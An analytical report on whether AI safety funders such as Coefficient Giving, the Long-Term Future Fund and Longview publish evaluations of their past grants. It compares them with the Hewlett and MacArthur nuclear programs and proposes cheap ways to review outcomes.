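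The database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Coefficient doesn't want to take undue credit for other donors' work. He put these donors' share at about 15% of what Coefficient raised or directed in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving, their share in 2025 was roughly a fifth, or over $200 million out of more than $1 billion. Berger also said Coefficient might drop the database, which almost duplicates Good Ventures' own.

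### What the yearly letters admit

In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky compared the year's progress with the goals he had published a year earlier. Berger's recent letters make this comparison less systematically, but two of them discuss mistakes at some length.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, described three problems, including a slow start on lead poisoning and hiring too slowly for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. Staff had considered working on lead since 2019 and commissioned a report on it, which came out in 2021. They took another two and a half years to start in earnest, and made only three grants on lead in the meantime. Grants for work on global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled.

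The third mistake was a grant to buy Wytham Abbey in Oxford as an event space for people working on catastrophic risks. Critics mocked it as a castle for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. Berger regretted not objecting, because the purchase harmed the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. Coefficient had agreed in advance with the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, that it would ask for a sale if the building wasn't cost-effective enough, and it later asked for one. More funders could set a condition like this at the start.

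Berger didn't think the grant became a mistake just because it later fell below Coefficient's standard. Staff had approved it when they expected another funder, the FTX Future Fund, to give tens of billions of dollars to the same causes. The fund collapsed in late 2022, and Berger admitted the forecast was badly wrong. It's fair to judge a grant by what staff knew at the time, but the forecast was part of the decision, so a full review would also cover why they believed it.

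In the next letter, Berger added that Coefficient had spent too slowly on technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended. For several years, it also had no one clearly in charge of grants for AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models.

In four of these five mistakes, Coefficient did too little or acted too late. These may be its most important mistakes, but they are also easy for a growing funder to admit, because the remedy is to hire more people and spend more money. Wytham Abbey is the only grant among the five. An organization willing to fund work with a 90% chance of failure should have many more disappointing grants to describe.

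The letter about 2025 presents the organization's record as a list of successes and describes no failed grants. One of the successes is a program now called MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The program was a side project for some students when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.

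The 80% is impressive but doesn't show how many of these people MATS brought into the field. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have found similar work anyway. It could choose by lottery among applicants it rates about equally, and a few years later compare the careers of those it accepted and those it rejected, much as researchers did with New York's small high schools.

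### How well staff predict results

When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 382 as true and 361 as false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzes the results.

Some of the 361 false predictions may have been good forecasts, such as when a program officer gave something a 20% chance and it didn't happen. Prieto therefore used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Coefficient's staff scored 0.217, close to the 0.21 of untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that used different questions.

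The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and it was about 0.25 here because roughly half of them happened. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, so the calibration error must have been about 0.004.

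Staff were therefore well calibrated overall. The main exception was that things they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although they made just eight such predictions. They achieved only about 15% of the highest possible resolution, which Prieto suggests was because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

Good calibration is encouraging because hits-based giving depends on accurate estimates of the odds. But the published examples mostly concern near-term events, such as whether a grantee will hire analysts or whether Coefficient will want to renew the grant. They don't show whether staff can recognize a project with a small chance of enormous success.

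The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, so they could interpret unclear outcomes in their own favor. More than a third of the predictions that were due had no score yet, often because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. Someone else could score a random sample to check for bias.

Even with these weaknesses, the study is more informative than the 80% success rate in Hewlett's nuclear program, because Coefficient's staff had to state a probability before they knew the result. The study is also old, and Coefficient has made most of its AI grants, by value, since 2022. According to Coefficient, staff still often make such predictions, so an updated study of the AI grants alone should take fairly little work.

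### Lessons from other people's grants

Open Philanthropy also collected 28 pieces on what it had learned about philanthropy. Most explain how it chooses causes and makes grants, and none is a case study of a grant that failed. One explains why openness is hard for a funder and why staff are no longer puzzled that so few major foundations are open. Berger's later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, written after the organization had given away more than $4 billion, also begins with how to choose causes.

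Coefficient has been more willing to pay for studies of other funders. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies the organization commissioned, on subjects such as marriage equality, the price of HIV drugs and nuclear nonproliferation. It also published its internal review of the historian's work on one of them.

Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a related literature review, examines the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the US helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. It credits a study funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations with a significant role in persuading the two senators behind the act. The program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Another review covers the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky,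 2019) describes Pugwash as particularly relevant to reducing catastrophic risks.

These histories help explain how a grant can influence policy. But most of the commissioned case studies cover well-known successes, so they can't show how often similar grants work. MacArthur, which helped pay for the Nunn-Lugar study, later spent about $100 million on nuclear work with no visible path to its main goals. Coefficient could ask the same historians to study a few of its own old grants, including some it considers failures.

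### How Coefficient ends programs

Coefficient's best-documented exit was from criminal justice reform in the US, on which it had spent over $130 million in six years. Robinson and Berger (2021) explained in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that the best global aid charities did more good per dollar. Coefficient's criminal justice staff moved to a new organization, Just Impact, which received about $50 million for 3.5 years of work.

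That is about $14 million a year, or two thirds of the program's earlier average. The MacArthur Foundation was similarly generous when it left the nuclear field, with closing grants of about $10 million a year, roughly 60% of its earlier spending. Coefficient's arrangement also kept the experienced staff together, but it left grantees dependent on Just Impact's choices and its ability to find other donors.

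Robinson and Berger credited the criminal justice team with "some notable wins" but published no evaluation of them. They called the new organization, Just Impact, an experiment that might become a model for other programs. Berger wrote in 2024 that he wanted to revisit the idea, but he didn't do so in his next two letters. The initial funding should have run out around May 2025, so Coefficient could now report whether Just Impact attracted other donors and whether independence helped.

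The exits of 2024 went less smoothly. Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Based on the 2023 giving reported in Berger's letter, that would be at most about $38 million a year. Good Ventures wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. Its announcement did not include a full list of the causes.

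Good Ventures also declined at that time to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding this research, along with a wider range of right-of-center work on AI policy. Changing its mind was reasonable, but people in a small field may have taken other jobs by the time funding resumes.

Coefficient Giving most recently exited forecasting, which became a separate program in 2024. On 25 February 2026 it told applicants for forecasting grants that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund closed on 30 March, although other Coefficient funds still make some forecasting grants.

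| Exit | Main reason given | Notice | Closing money | Results published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice (2021) | Other causes do more good per dollar | Unclear | About $50M over 3.5 years | Praise without figures |
| Good Ventures' smaller causes (2024) | Funders' limited time and conviction | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Forecasting (2026) | None in the public notices | About five weeks from public notice to closure | Some pending applications | A list of the kinds of work it funded |
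| MacArthur, nuclear weapons (2021) | No clear path to the goals in time | About three years | About $30M | An outside evaluation |

Only the criminal justice exit comes close to following the usual advice on notice and closing grants. Coefficient may have treated grantees better in private than the public record suggests, particularly in 2024, when it told them before the announcement. Of these funders, only MacArthur published outside evidence about whether the work it was ending had succeeded.

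### The public record on AI

Open Philanthropy's 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* is the closest thing to an overview of Coefficient's early AI grants. It lists 37 grants made since 2015 that aimed at least partly to improve how governments and companies handle AI. It explains the priorities behind them but doesn't assess what they achieved.

The post explains why failure can be worse in AI policy than in most hits-based giving. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing would have an expected value of 40 units. If the chance of success stayed the same but the grant also had a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value would fall to 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). Even when staff succeeded in promoting a policy, such as tighter regulation, they often couldn't tell whether it would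 make catastrophe more or less likely.

A review of AI grants therefore has to look for harm as well as wasted money. Berger came close to doing so in the letter about 2024. A year earlier, he had credited grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. By 2025, California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organized lobby was fighting such laws. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped cause this backlash. An outside evaluator could investigate by interviewing officials and opponents of the bill, who would have less reason than grantees to flatter Coefficient.

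Berger gave "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending" as one reason Coefficient had spent too little on technical AI safety research. Someone at Coefficient had evidently judged the earlier grants, at least informally, and found them disappointing enough to limit new ones. But Berger didn't say which grants had disappointed or how staff had measured their returns.

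He thinks Coefficient was slow to notice that better AI models were making this research more productive. Its technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The new projects should do better if the early ones disappointed because the models were too weak for useful experiments, but if Coefficient picked weak teams or unhelpful questions, it could repeat the mistake with three times the money. Even a short retrospective on the early grants would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

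When staff consider renewing a grant, they also gather evidence about how it went. Coefficient recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. In its announcement, Coefficient praises both organizations' work but doesn't review what the earlier grants achieved.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced a new name for the AI program, Navigating Transformative AI, but said the organization wasn't changing how it evaluated possible grants. The organization has since sped up approvals. Coefficient Giving says that by September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. One $10 million grant, to help start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. Speed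 may be worth the risk when AI is advancing this quickly, but lighter checks before a grant make it more important to review the results afterward.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member would oversee its work on safety and governance. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that it also gave OpenAI a valuable endorsement. Other critics feared that the money would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

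Karnofsky has since publicly answered questions about the grant. He accepts that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but thinks OpenAI has also done some good and set important precedents. The search found no published retrospective in which Coefficient weighs the grant's benefits against its possible harm.

In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who appears to have inside knowledge said Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety. The commenter added that it is hard to prove what difference one board member made, and that there may be legal limits on what people can disclose. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

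That is probably right, but the grant could have sped OpenAI up without being essential to its survival. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was a large contribution. But the same person recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to take part without pressing for the money. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the grant did little to speed up AI, and the board seat and the endorsement matter more in judging it. Coefficient could publish its own view on this without revealing what happened in board meetings.

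### One think tank, two funders

Coefficient and Hewlett both funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) announced $55 million over five years to launch CSET, explained the grant and acknowledged some of its risks. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million over three years. CSET described the new money as a vote of confidence in its work and "policy outcomes", and said its funding totaled more than $100 million.

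A renewal of that size suggests Coefficient's staff were pleased with CSET, but outsiders can't tell what evidence persuaded them. CSET was promoting its work in its announcement, so the announcement isn't independent evidence.

Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), a page for a single grant, is no better. It records a one-year grant of $275,000, made after the Cyber Initiative had closed. It states in a few lines that CSET has helped policy leaders respond to the rapid expansion of AI, but offers no evidence.

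But Hewlett also published the outside evaluation of its whole Cyber Initiative. An evaluation that broad can't show how much CSET itself achieved, but it includes unwelcome findings about the kind of work CSET does, such as doubts about whether policymakers had learned much.

Coefficient's two largest grants to CSET totaled $93.9 million, more than half of what Hewlett spent on the entire initiative. The median price of Hewlett's evaluations between 2013 and 2016 was $137,000. A study of CSET at that price would have cost about 0.15% of the two grants. The evaluators could have picked several policies that CSET believes it influenced, interviewed officials whom CSET hadn't suggested, and checked early drafts of the policies for CSET's analysis.

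## What have other AI safety funders published about past grants?

Smaller AI safety funders have published more than Coefficient Giving about what happened after particular grants, but mostly about grants they chose to highlight. The broadest public check on results covers 23 early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. An outsider evaluated them and found that about half did at least as well as expected. The fund later made hundreds more grants and closed in 2026 without publishing a wider review. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends where to donate, has also assessed two of the funders, but mainly examined how they made decisions.

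### The Long-Term Future Fund's reports

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and gave small grants to individuals and new projects, increasingly in AI safety. Most of its managers worked on the fund part-time alongside other work in the field. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totaling just under $35 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund described its grants in payout reports, which it published less often as it grew. Its *May 2021* report (2021) covers 27 grants made since the previous November. The report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covers 327 grants over 16 months, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers 141 grants over 11 months. The 2024 report appears to be the last, although the fund stayed open for more than two years afterward. EA Funds' animal welfare fund kept publishing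 reports through the end of 2025.

These reports mainly explain why the fund made each grant, but some managers also wrote what they thought of a grant afterwards. In early 2022, Linchuan Zhang felt unsure about giving $200,000 to the founders of Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He later felt "really good about it", but by June 2023 he was more confused about its value, partly because money for such projects had become scarcer. Dated notes like these let readers see a judgment change, but the person judging the grant is the one who recommended it.

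The 2024 report describes six grants at length, and two of those descriptions have a separate note on outcomes. For example, a $1,500 grant for computing time led to a published test, which found that AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks often don't do so on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that the highlighted grants are probably unrepresentative. Another 13 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly at all.

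Even a grant with impressive results can be hard to judge. The fund had supported Logan Smith, whose team used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable patterns inside language models. Zhang thought such work was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the team's part in it, because Anthropic had published similar and more convincing work at about the same time. Zhang included the objection and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. Gaps in expertise like this are a reason a fund might want outside specialists to review its technical grants.

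### Sempere's evaluation of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) examined two early grant rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23.

| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
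| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere deliberately used a quick method, searching Google and two online forums for each grantee and consulting few other people. Sempere judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or something of similar value.

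Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", but noted that views matter only if the videos lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors. The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant for a community center in Moscow, which he rated "as successful as expected", based largely on the organizer's account.

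Sempere showed the full list to some of the fund's managers but did not publish it. He thought grantees might find public ratings unfair or stressful, and that a mistaken rating could do real harm to a private individual. Many grantees had probably taken sensible risks that didn't work out. This is a better reason for secrecy than most foundations have, because a bad rating of a person is more personal than a bad rating of a strategy. But the public can't check the ratings without the list.

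Sempere described the success rate as 30% to 40%. It was slightly higher in his table, where 11 of the 23 grants (48%), with about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information had also succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some of them may have, because Sempere followed up with a few quiet grantees and found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

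For a fund that depends on a few large successes, though, the success rate isn't very informative. A modest project that slightly beat a low expectation gets the same rating as one that changed its field. One reader suggested adding a category for grants that did far better than expected, which would have helped. The most useful finding may be that people who had already done similar work tended to do better, but with only 23 grants, this is just a reasonable guess.

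The director of EA Funds welcomed the evaluation. EA Funds also said it might pay $2,000 for any future evaluation that forum readers rated highly, whatever its conclusions, but it is unclear whether it ever did. The 23 grants were less than 3% of those the fund eventually made.

### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that lets people switch it off. A donor later investigated and found no finished game. The donor also claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse", including online creators who had published almost nothing and researchers with no papers, and argued that after seven years the fund owed its supporters a thorough evaluation.

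Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. The fund had approved it when money for such projects was unusually plentiful and good ideas were hard to find. But he argued that most early-stage ventures end this way, and that $100,000 buys only a few months of a skilled programmer's time.

The fund required progress reports every six months but had not tied the payments to results. One of its managers believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and was wary of demanding money back when nobody had agreed in advance how much progress was enough. Setting such criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

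The donor had assumed that the fund analyzed grants as rigorously as GiveWell does. Habryka replied that for work on the long-term future, "such analysis does not exist", and told people who wanted it to give elsewhere. Another manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was more than $5 million, so GiveWell could justify studying each one far more closely.

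The fund could have reported how many of its grantees delivered what they had promised without estimating the value of any of it. The donor's main complaint was that the fund had paid for a game that didn't exist, and checking that requires only a search and an email. Habryka is right that nobody can calculate the effect of a game about AI the way GiveWell estimates the effect of malaria nets. People disagree even about the value of a finished game. An earlier game about a machine that makes paperclips attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant in the argument knew of nobody it had brought into AI safety, and another knew several people who had first encountered the ideas through it.

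The complaint about "numerous other cases" is harder to assess because the donor didn't list them. A search for embarrassing grants will find some at any fund that takes risks, so an evaluator would need a fair sample, as another reader argued. The reader also thought that some kinds of failure should worry donors more than others. Research can fail for good reasons, and nobody can predict which videos will become popular, but a fund that often pays for content that never gets made is probably choosing its grantees badly.

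The fund's managers agreed they should publish more retrospective evaluations. They had commissioned some work of this kind but were "unhappy with the results", and one manager suspected that finding a better approach should be a priority for the following six months. They didn't say publicly what was wrong with the commissioned work. If the evaluators found too little information, that would have been worth publishing, because it would have shown that the fund needed better records.

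No broad retrospective seems to have followed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalized versions of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. These examples help donors see what an extra dollar would fund, but don't show how any earlier grant turned out.

### What the fund left behind

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. Its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders had entered the field, that they had more valuable things to do, and that some of the grants they liked best created legal risks for their parent charity. They planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves and give $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The announcement doesn't assess the LTFF's past grants. EA Funds called the LTFF "highly impactful" when it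 launched the new fund, but the only evidence it gave was the number of grants and the many projects that had received their first money from the LTFF.

A review would still be worth doing. The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because its track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". Some of those people still make grants, through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and a new platform called Lightcone Commons, so the fund's past results would help donors decide how much to trust them.

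An evaluator could draw 100 of the 820 grants at random, contact the grantees, and publish only the totals to protect individuals. That would estimate the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, compared with about 20 for a sample of 23. Each grant would have only a 12% chance of selection, so the sample would probably miss the fund's few greatest successes, and the evaluator should examine those separately. One reader of the video game dispute suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation, which would have come to about $700,000 over the fund's lifetime. That would have been enough for five studies at the median price Hewlett paid a decade ago.

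The new fund has promised quarterly reports with an assessment of impact, the first before the end of 2026. It also plans to include private grants in its totals. EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by these reports. This is a good commitment, although the first report can hardly cover results because the fund will be only a few months old.

### An outside check on two funders

In 2023 Giving What We Can assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, to decide whether to recommend them. The funders had not commissioned these third-party evaluations, which is rare in philanthropy. But Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, disclosed a serious conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund the year before and had written its public reports. It gave up that role partway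 through the evaluation.

Michael Townsend and a colleague had about ten working days per funder, including planning and correspondence. For Longview, they read internal procedures, a list of expert advisers, and some private information about every grant the fund had made. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. They needed to look beyond the fund because many of its grants went to projects that another donor would otherwise have paid for. In such cases, a donation to the fund mostly frees up money for other work, so the donation's value depends on how Longview and other funders use that money.

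Townsend found that Longview consulted suitable experts, considered arguments against each grant, and explained its reasoning clearly. He wrote much less about results. For one older grant, Longview had forecast what the grantee would achieve but hadn't checked all of its forecasts. Townsend checked them using public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview told him that it checked its forecasts only when it was considering renewing a grant.

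The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on renewals to review past grants. One of its managers expected to follow up mainly when grantees applied again, because the review would then affect a funding decision. This is efficient, but grantees who failed are probably the least likely to reapply, so a funder that checks only renewals tends to overestimate its success.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) was more critical of the Long-Term Future Fund. It reports that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to respond faster and keep more and better records of its reasoning. With weak records, a later evaluator can't tell whether a grant failed for a reason the managers had foreseen. But Townsend thought the fund's public explanations were more even-handed than Longview's. He blamed his own organization, Giving What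 We Can, for leaving the arguments against Longview's grants out of the reports it wrote.

Giving What We Can couldn't tell which fund did more good per dollar and knew of no clearly better option, so it recommended both and split the money in its own fund for catastrophic risks equally between them. That was a reasonable way to choose between the available funds, but the recommendation is weak evidence that either had achieved much. A funder can reason carefully and still be wrong about what reduces the risk from AI, and an evaluator can't discover this by reading the funder's documents for ten days.

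*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) listed re-evaluating both funds among the next priorities. Longview then decided to close its fund too, so both funds may close before anyone re-evaluates them. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the organization's 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team. Giving What We Can will most likely evaluate that fund in early 2027.

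In its 2024 report on the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy gave an update on every grant from the year before. Longview wrote the updates itself, but covering every grant meant it couldn't leave out the disappointing ones, and more funders could do the same. Longview promises a final report on the fund later in 2026. These reports cover a small part of Longview's work, because the fund has granted only a little over $3.5 million in four years, while Longview gave $60 million in 2025 alone.

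### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process, which Lightcone Commons has also adopted. Evaluators each rank the applicants, and the donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also introduced matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money from others.

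It is unclear whether the fund has published any review of how its earlier grants turned out. Its system is unusually well suited to one because several evaluators rank the same projects before anyone knows the results. The fund could check after three years whose favorites had done best, and donors could then give more weight to evaluators with good records rather than relying on reputation. The comparison would be fairest if it also covered rejected projects, many of which probably found money elsewhere.

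Manifund publicly lists its grants, amounts and dates, so outsiders can at least see all of them. While raising money for 2026, it also looked back at what its "regrantors", the individuals it trusts to choose grants, had funded since 2023. It described successes such as a $7,200 grant for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

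Its main example is a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, an AI safety research group that had no earlier funding. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated its grant like an early investment in a company and estimated that the "stake" had grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given in total, so Manifund concluded that this one grant had paid for the entire program.

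GiveWell made the same argument about Hewlett's program, but it is weaker here. GiveWell could count donations to charities whose effects researchers had studied, while Manifund counts money that another funder has promised to an organization that hasn't yet spent most of it. A large grant shows that Coefficient's staff think highly of Resolution, and they may be right, but the research could still fail. Also, if the true value is more than about a third below Manifund's estimate, the Timaeus grant doesn't cover the cost of the program.

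Manifund argues that because its giving is hits-based, "a few successes can prove the value of our program". That would be true if it had measured the successes well and counted the cost of everything else. The successes it describes received about $740,000, or 14% of the total, and the post doesn't discuss any failed grants. Manifund also asked Anthropic's Claude to rank its best past grants, and included six of Claude's choices in its list. An AI model could just as easily search for grants with no visible results, and a person could contact the grantees. That would be a cheap way to repeat Sempere's evaluation every year.

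### Newer and more conventional funders

Some funders with broader interests publish annual reports that cover AI. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* describes a fund that gave $1.67 million to ten grantees working on nuclear weapons, biological threats, AI and other dangers. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* covers its grantees' impact, including their work on harms to marginalized groups. Funders also use reports like these to attract support, so they can't replace an independent evaluation.

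It is unclear whether the largest newcomers have plans to evaluate their AI safety grants. These newcomers are the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a conventional research funder) and Humanity AI (a coalition of foundations backed by MacArthur).

A coalition especially needs to decide early who will do the checking, because each member may assume that another has done it. This happened when Carnegie joined other foundations in Zimbabwe. If Humanity AI set dates for its goals, as MacArthur did in its nuclear program, and hired an evaluator before making most of its grants, it could learn whether its plan was working while it still had money to change it.

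## Are there good reasons for AI safety funders to evaluate less?

AI safety funders have good reasons to avoid slow reviews and to keep some findings private, but much weaker reasons not to check what their grants achieved. Their best argument is that evaluation takes time from a small number of grantmakers, who already struggle to give money away fast enough. That is a reason to commission a few short outside studies of the largest grants and check the rest quickly. No funder seems to have published a full case for evaluating less, so most of the reasons below come from job advertisements, emails and replies to critics.

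### The case for copying conventional foundations

Jason Green-Lowe made the sharpest case for conventional methods in a June 2025 essay. Green-Lowe had led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress on AI safety and had just run out of money. In the essay, Green-Lowe criticizes Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and makes clear that all five had refused to fund CAIP.

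Green-Lowe looked up these funders' AI safety grantmakers on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. Six had worked for charities outside the effective altruism movement, but none appeared to have made grants at a conventional foundation. The survey was quick and left out people who worked on other causes. One of the people left out, Carl Robichaud of Longview, had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, so at least one funder had someone with such experience on staff.

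The essay also claims that the funders apply no formal criteria to most grants on AI policy and tell applicants little about their decisions. These claims are partly overstated. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria, including an applicant's track record and the project's cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them "holistically". LTFF managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. But neither funder explained how an applicant could earn a particular score. In its rejection email to CAIP, Open Philanthropy said it doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak, but didn't say what results it had counted.

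This matters for learning from past grants because an evaluator needs to know what the funder expected. Green-Lowe never learned how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills the donors wanted from CAIP's $2 million. By contrast, each program earned points for results in the grant competitions for homelessness services that Green-Lowe had helped run for five years in about 30 counties. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

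Green-Lowe wants each large funder to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from conventional foundations, and to publish scoring criteria. Staff could overrule a score if they wrote down why. Green-Lowe estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants would provide at least $600,000 a year for this work.

These proposals are mostly about how to choose grants. Scored criteria would give later evaluators something to check, but a funder could adopt every proposal and still never find out whether its grants had worked. Green-Lowe's wider conclusion, that donors should move money from research to advocacy, would also have helped CAIP. The complaint about missing records is easier to trust because Green-Lowe published the emails.

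### Success may be visible only when it's too late

Green-Lowe accepts that measuring results is one of the main difficulties. A malaria charity can count cases, but nobody can count AI catastrophes one at a time, and by the time one happens it may be too late to change the grants. When a reader objected that funders can still measure an advocacy group's progress, Green-Lowe agreed, but said this takes more deliberate effort than measuring progress against malaria.

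Hewlett and MacArthur faced the same problem with nuclear war. Hewlett wrote in its introduction to the evaluation of its nuclear program that tracing the causes of a policy win is "fraught with uncertainty", but it paid for the study anyway. The evaluators of the nuclear and cyber programs examined the steps that were supposed to lead to the final outcome rather than the outcome itself, and this was enough to cast doubt on MacArthur's plan.

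An AI safety funder could do the same. If it pays for research on detecting deception in AI models, it can ask whether other researchers have reproduced the results and whether any AI company uses the method. If it pays for policy work, it can ask whether officials used the advice and whether companies then changed what they did.

AI adds a difficulty because people in AI safety disagree about whether some of their field's apparent successes, such as helping a safety-minded company grow, made the world safer. By contrast, most people who work on nuclear security would agree that losing control of plutonium is bad. An evaluator can't settle the disagreement in AI safety, but can still establish what happened, so that people who disagree about its value are arguing about the same facts.

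### Did the nuclear and cyber evaluations improve any decisions?

Copying these evaluations would be a waste if nobody had used them. The best evidence of use is how MacArthur spent its last $30 million for nuclear work. According to the foundation, the 2020 evaluation had suggested bringing more kinds of people into the field, looking for alternatives to nuclear deterrence, and studying how nuclear power's role in climate policy affects security. MacArthur spent $12.9 million on those three areas, about half of the money its evaluators later examined, and says the areas came out of the evaluation process.

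MacArthur didn't take all the evaluators' advice. Its final grants had no separate aim of putting public pressure on political leaders, a gap the evaluators had pointed out. MacArthur's published closing evaluation found that the field still hadn't built public support for its policies. The new grants also had mixed results. The earlier evaluation clearly influenced how MacArthur spent the money, but it's hard to say whether the money did more good as a result.

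The evaluation probably influenced the decision to leave the field as well. Each big bet had a midpoint review, and Valerie Chang, who ran the nuclear program, told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur decided to wind it down based on that information. But one grantee recalled that by mid-2020 MacArthur had a new president and had lost its lead nuclear program officer, so nobody was left to defend the program. With different people in charge, the same evaluation might have led to a redesign.

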